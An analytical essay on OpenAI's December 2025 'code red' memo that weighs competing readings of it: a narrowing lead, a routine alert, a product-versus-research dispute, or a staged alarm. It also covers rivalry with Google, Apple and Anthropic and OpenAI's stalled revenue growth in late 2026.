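Commentators disagreed about what the memos revealed, partly because they meant different things by OpenAI's lead. OpenAI could be ahead in model quality, users or revenue, and a change in one doesn't always change the others. ChatGPT loses few users to a better rival model if most people don't notice the difference, and new users add little revenue if they don't pay.

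When Altman sent the "code red" memo, Google was ahead on the main model tests, but ChatGPT had the most users. OpenAI also earned much more than Anthropic, whose strength was selling to businesses. OpenAI had projected $13 billion in revenue for 2025. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts Anthropic's 2025 sales at $4.6 billion.

A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, developers would stop buying access to OpenAI's models. Google might then give Gemini away and destroy the market for ChatGPT subscriptions too.

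### The view that OpenAI was losing its lead

The day after The Information's reporters broke the "rough vibes" story, they discussed a "narrowing lead", according to the episode description of *Sam Altman’s Warning About Google* (2025). *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the Journal in December, called the code red moment the most serious challenge yet to OpenAI's lead. The article said that if rivals kept taking market share, OpenAI might be unable to pay for its computing contracts and could struggle to stay in business.

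Some of the evidence for this view was weaker than it looked. Kahn and colleagues cited preliminary figures from the analytics firm Similarweb, which showed ChatGPT's web visits falling roughly 2.6%, from about 6 billion in October 2025 to 5.844 billion in November. But November is 3.2% shorter than October, so daily traffic may not have fallen. Gemini's visits rose 14.3% to 1.351 billion despite the shorter month, though ChatGPT still had more than four times as many.

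The evidence from business customers was more worrying for OpenAI. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of that market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI objected that Menlo had invested in Anthropic, and said that more than a million business customers used OpenAI's tools. Menlo's conflict of interest is a good reason to treat its estimate with caution, but OpenAI's customer count doesn't refute it, because some customers spend very little and many buy from several suppliers.

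Google could also reach people who had never chosen a chatbot, because it had nine products with more than a billion users each. The economist Ajay Agrawal told Fortune that people were moving to Gemini partly because Google had built it into everything.

ChatGPT nevertheless kept its lead in users through 2026. It had 1.2 billion weekly users by October, according to 孙's *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. That was 50% more than in late 2025. Gemini had passed 1 billion monthly users by August, according to Heath's Time cover story *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), as summarized in 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026). That was an increase of at least 54%, similar to ChatGPT's growth, though weekly and monthly totals are not directly comparable.

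It is harder to say who led in model quality. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Time that the company's models had consistently led coding benchmarks, but 爱范儿 described OpenAI as a follower in both models and revenue. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that GPT-6.2 later got a poor reception. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was very impressed by how well GPT-6.2 operated a computer. By late 2026, the best model depended heavily on the task.

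### The view that the alert was routine

OpenAI's leaders presented the code red as an ordinary precaution. In the podcast published on 18 December 2025, Altman told Kantrowitz that such alerts were "relatively low stakes, somewhat frequent things to do". He compared competition to a pandemic, in which early action is worth much more than later action. He said Gemini 3 had so far affected OpenAI less than the company had feared.

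Altman conceded that Gemini 3 had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products and strategy. He expected ChatGPT's lead over other chatbots to grow, but he still called Google a huge threat, as PC Gamer reported in *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'*.

OpenAI's earlier alerts support Altman's claim that code reds were fairly frequent. His description of them as "low stakes" is less convincing, because he had postponed advertising while the company needed rapid revenue growth to meet its commitments. He also assessed Gemini 3 only four weeks after its release, and people may take longer than that to switch chatbots.

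Mark Chen, the head of research, had sounded confident even before the alert. In Core Memory's podcast *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), recorded a few days after Gemini 3's release, he said OpenAI had internal models "at the level of Gemini 3" and would release them soon. He also said OpenAI had spent six months strengthening its pretraining and could now compete with Gemini 3 "easily" in that area.

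Both men had reasons to sound confident. Altman's interview also covered how OpenAI would pay for its data centers and when it might go public, so investors were part of his audience. Chen was trying to keep his researchers. He said in the same podcast that Meta had tried to hire half of his direct reports.

Chen's claim is easier to check, and GPT-5.2's strong results in December broadly support it. Those results don't show that OpenAI had caught up in pretraining, since a company can also improve a model's scores through later training. Chen cautioned that benchmarks "only tell you so much".

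Altman was less reassuring in August 2026. "We clearly had some missteps as a company", he told Time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). He said OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in both product direction and pretraining. The quoted remarks don't include a date for this, so they don't contradict Chen, who may have been describing a recovery. But they make the trouble sound deeper than a brief scare over one rival's model.

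### The dispute between product leaders and researchers

The Journal interpreted the memo as Altman taking sides in a years-long argument. Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, wanted to put more resources into ChatGPT. Simo told staff that OpenAI should help people find the value in ChatGPT's existing features before building new ones. Researchers prioritized technology that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outthink people at almost any task.

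The two groups wanted different things from the models. Under its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had put great effort into reasoning models, which were too slow for many everyday requests, such as drafting an email.

Computing power was limited too. Chen told Core Memory that he and Pachocki ranked about 300 research projects every month or two to decide which would get chips. More computing power went to exploratory research than to training the models OpenAI released. Chen also argued against rushing out small updates to get ahead of a competitor for a few weeks. Soon afterwards, Altman told staff that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena.

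According to Low, an OpenAI spokeswoman denied any conflict between the two philosophies and said the company planned to spread AGI's benefits through wide use of AI tools. The goals could fit together that way in the long run, but the teams pursuing them can still compete for the same chips.

On stage on 9 December, Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, called the alert "a way of forcing company focus" and said many businesses did the same from time to time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*). He added that it was "quite refreshing" for a company "doing a bazillion things". An employee who worked on ChatGPT similarly told Kahn and colleagues that the mood was focused but not panicked. Both accounts fit the Journal's, since concentrating on ChatGPT meant delaying other projects.

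The Journal's claim that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of AGI is more doubtful. The reporters wrote that Altman was "suggesting" this, but did not quote him saying it. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* then called it "a damning admission". Simo later said that long-term research continued during the alert, which suggests that Altman had changed priorities for only part of the company.

Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher who had worked on o1, left OpenAI in January 2026 because he wanted to do riskier research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports his view that companies focused on user growth no longer had room for such work. Asked about ads in ChatGPT, he replied, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models." He also thought Google had caught up because OpenAI moved too slowly and made mistakes, though he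 was vague about what they were.

In Time's account, as reported by 爱范儿, OpenAI had almost the opposite problem: it had cared too much about research and too little about products. Its models did well on benchmarks, but its coding tools were worse at practical tasks such as resuming interrupted work or handling many files. Both criticisms could be right, since Tworek wanted more freedom for researchers and the Time account concerns coding products.

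OpenAI then cut its Atlas browser as well as Sora, and moved staff and computing power to Codex. By late August Simo and Lightcap had left, according to eWeek, and Brockman was running most of the business. The priorities Altman set in the memo had lasted a few months at most.

### The suspicion that Altman staged the alarm

On 10 December 2025, the Newcomer podcast raised the more cynical possibility that the alert was a calculated move before a major release rather than a genuine crisis. The description of Newcomer's *OpenAI Code Red* (2025) suggests that Altman might be creating a "we turned the ship around" story, but offers no evidence for this.

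The timing makes the theory somewhat plausible. In the memo, Altman promised a new reasoning model within about a week, and Chen had already said that OpenAI had models as good as Gemini 3. So Altman could expect good news soon after raising the alarm.

But Altman had warned staff about Google in October, well before that release. The alert also delayed products that would have earned money, and it lasted more than five weeks longer than planned, which doesn't fit a story of quick recovery. News of a crisis could also frighten investors and business customers. No public evidence shows that OpenAI leaked the memo on purpose. Altman may have welcomed a dramatic contrast with the next release, but that is a much weaker claim than saying he invented the problem.

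### Google, Apple or Anthropic

Some people thought OpenAI was watching the wrong competitor. According to Low, Altman told journalists at a lunch in New York on 8 December that the real battle would be with Apple. He thought devices would shape how people used AI, and that current smartphones were poorly suited to AI companions. OpenAI had bought a hardware startup from Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, and was hiring heavily from Apple.

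The prediction that Apple would be OpenAI's main rival concerned consumer devices, a market OpenAI had not yet entered. Ive had said in November 2025 that the first device would arrive in less than two years, and in August 2026 eWeek still listed consumer devices among the company's ambitions. Apple may yet prove to be OpenAI's main rival, but the prediction did not address Google's challenge to ChatGPT in 2025.

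The case for Anthropic had better evidence. Businesses, and software engineers in particular, already favored the company for its coding tools and reputation for safety, as Nolan reported the week after the memo. Tworek later praised the company for achieving so much with fewer people and less computing power than its rivals.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026. In August, Time put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, and credited much of Anthropic's progress to its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's share prospectus, which is firmer evidence, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, according to 孙, while OpenAI told investors that its revenue was $10 billion. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI今年Q3营收首次达百亿美元，环比大增近50%* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, cautions that the two companies have counted revenue differently. However, the difference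 in method would have to account for about 41% of Anthropic's figure to close the gap entirely.

Altman's December 2025 alert concerned ChatGPT, and Google was the stronger competitor for ordinary users. Anthropic's revenue was much smaller then, and the reversal doesn't prove that it was already OpenAI's most dangerous rival. But there were already public signs of Anthropic's strength with businesses, and improving a consumer chatbot was an indirect way to respond to that strength.

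OpenAI's weakness with businesses had causes besides model quality and marketing. Friar said in November 2026 that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's cloud service had held it back, according to 杨. Anthropic had shown Friar how useful it was to sell through several cloud companies, and OpenAI planned to do more of that in 2027.

### OpenAI's revenue in late 2026

For a time, OpenAI seemed to be recovering. Its third-quarter revenue was nearly 50% higher than in the second quarter. Friar said business revenue had doubled and consumer revenue had grown 20%, so businesses supplied roughly three-quarters of the increase. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) said on 11 November that OpenAI had "regained momentum" with new models, price cuts and AI agents.

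On 3 December the Journal reported that growth had stalled. According to Forlini, annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly the same as two months earlier and around 20% below OpenAI's internal target. That implies a target of roughly $62.5 billion.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's annualized revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-year | $24 billion | DT Next |
| August | About $40 billion | Time, in eWeek |
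| End of September | About $50 billion | Bloomberg, in IT之家 |
| End of November | About $50 billion | The Journal, in Forlini |

The optimistic and pessimistic reports are compatible because they cover different months. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter equals $40 billion a year, so OpenAI could reach an annualized $50 billion by the end of September only because its sales were rising quickly during the quarter. Sales then stopped rising. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) places the sales trouble in the third quarter, but sales were still growing quickly then.

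Annualized revenue is an informal measure. A company can calculate it from a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune which it uses. Small differences between the figures in the table therefore mean little, but two flat months after such fast growth would still be a marked change.

The Journal's sources partly blamed GPT-6.2's reception. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's story, reports that neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected. Even so, third-quarter revenue was 2.6 times that of a year earlier, so growth had not fallen to the single digits that some outlets said Altman had forecast for 2026.

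OpenAI responded that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and was still in the early stages of realizing AI's economic potential. It pointed to advertising, cybersecurity products and growth in business revenue. Advertising, which Altman had delayed in the "code red" memo, had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, about 6% of the total.

The stall made OpenAI's spending harder to support. The company expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to Forlini. But it had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at that rate. The Journal's 2025 warning that OpenAI might struggle to stay afloat had not come true, but the company had committed to about $750 billion in computing spending by the end of the decade, far more than its reserves.

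On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported another internal memo, from Brockman. He told staff that revenue would be OpenAI's most important business measure as it prepared to go public, according to Yildirim. Executives wanted staff to focus on "time-discounted revenue", in which money expected later counts for less than money earned now. At a discount rate of 50% a year, for example, a dollar expected in two years would count as 44 cents.

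Brockman also wrote that most projects should have a shorter horizon, "like six months", because two years was "an eternity in AI". In October 2025 Altman had asked most of OpenAI's researchers to stay focused on superintelligence, even if that left the company temporarily behind.
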